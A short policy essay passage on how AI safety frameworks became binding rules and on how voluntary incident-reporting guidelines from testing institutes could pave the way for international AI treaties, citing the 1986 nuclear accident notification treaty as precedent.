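Safety frameworks have already partly moved from voluntary practice to binding rules. Companies at the 2024 Seoul summit promised to publish them, the EU's Code of Practice described in 2025 what they should contain, and California then made them compulsory for large developers. But these rules came from governments that wanted to regulate, and they don't apply to a Chinese developer that sells only in China. Practice is even less likely to turn into rules limiting military AI, because armed forces keep their methods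 secret and have no customers who could demand compliance.

Governments may need both voluntary guidelines and treaties. The diplomats who wrote the 1986 treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents could draw on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published the year before. The testing institutes could draft a common form for reporting AI incidents without Washington's or Beijing's approval, and it might give negotiators a similar starting point after a serious AI accident.
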